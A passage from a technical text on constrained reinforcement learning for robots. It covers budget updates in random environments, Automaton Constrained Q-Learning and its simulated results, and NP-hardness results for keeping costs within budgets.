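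*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends budget tracking to random environments, for learning from recorded data. It updates the remaining budget $z$ by

$$z' = V_c(s') + \frac{z - Q_c(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $Q_c$ and $V_c$ are the expected future costs before and after the transition, as a trained critic estimates them. By our calculation, the new budget averages $(z-c)/\gamma$ over the possible next states, so outcomes with a higher expected cost receive more of the budget. This would suit the faulty robot, whose risk is unavoidable but small.

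### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* works with continuous states and comes closest to a learned form of pruning. It compiles a task into an automaton and extracts the condition the robot must satisfy in each automaton state. A safety score is positive while the condition holds and negative when it fails, and its size measures how far the robot is from the boundary between the two. For the kitchen rule, the score in the *carrying* state could be the distance to the kitchen.

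One network predicts the lowest safety score that will follow each action, and another predicts the reward. The robot takes the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted lowest score is above zero. Because the safety prediction covers the whole future, the robot can in principle reject the step onto the wet slope.

In a random environment, however, the network learns an average score. Suppose a shortcut leads to a score of $-1$ with probability 0.01 and $+1$ otherwise. The average is 0.98, so the robot may take the shortcut, which pruning would remove. The convergence proof for the learning method covers finite problems, but the method would still allow violations in a problem like this one.

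The experiments used three simulated robots, with five seeds and 5 million interactions each. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the robot completed the task safely, with the result for the better of two earlier methods in brackets.

| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, always avoid a region | 100% (3.8%) | 95% (15%) | 85% (8.8%) |
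| Avoid the region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60% (2.5%) | 97.5% (0%) | 87.5% (0%) |
| Loop between two goals, always avoid the region | 62.5% (0%) | 82.5% (0%) | 77.5% (0%) |

The task in the middle row has a safety rule that depends on history, like the kitchen rule in reverse. A failure in any row may mean that the robot broke the rule or didn't reach its goals, so the table doesn't give violation rates. The 60% success rate has a standard deviation of 54.8 points across seeds, as three complete successes and two complete failures would produce.

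Neither earlier method used a multiplier. One ended the episode at a violation, and the other applied a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step. The penalty method succeeded in 76% to 100% of episodes on tasks without a safety rule, so the safety rule seems to have made it fail. Removing the multiplier is evidently not enough for a method to succeed under such a rule.

A further test replaced the predicted lowest score with a discounted sum of costs, and the success rate on tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. The sum counted only actual violations, whereas the score also measures how close the robot is to a violation. The test therefore changed two things at once, and losing the score's advance warning of violations may explain much of the drop.

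The method also trained a robot arm to visit three points inside a storage cabinet without hitting the wall or table. The arm succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. The same policy then ran on a real arm.

### Harder problems with other budgets

Pruning is fast because, when the budget is zero, there is no budget to divide between actions. McMahan and Zhu (2024) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the running total of costs must stay within a budget throughout every run, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the problem's size.

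The difficulty is the same as in the knapsack problem. Suppose the robot can choose among three errands, worth 6, 5 and 5 at costs of 3, 2 and 2, with a budget of 3. The errands worth 5 give more reward per unit of cost, but only one of them fits, so the best choice is the errand worth 6. With many errands, no known method avoids searching through very many combinations in the worst case. If the budget applied only to the average cost, the robot could always run one of the errands worth 5 and run the other half the time, for an average reward of 7.5, and a linear program would find this solution quickly. With a budget of zero, the robot skips every errand that has a cost.

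With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this by encoding the problem of splitting a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Two zero budgets avoid this difficulty because pruning can mark the violation states of both rules. But the product grows with every rule, and ten rules with three automaton states each turn the building's four rooms into 236,196 product states.

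The problem is hard because costs can have many different sizes. If every cost is 0 or 1, an episode of $H$ steps has at most $H+1$ possible running totals, and adding the total to the state keeps the problem manageable. For costs of other sizes, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that matches the best reward if the policy may exceed its budget by a small $\varepsilon$. When the budget is zero and each violation has a cost of 1, an allowance of, say, 0.5 still permits no violations, because a single violation would exceed it.
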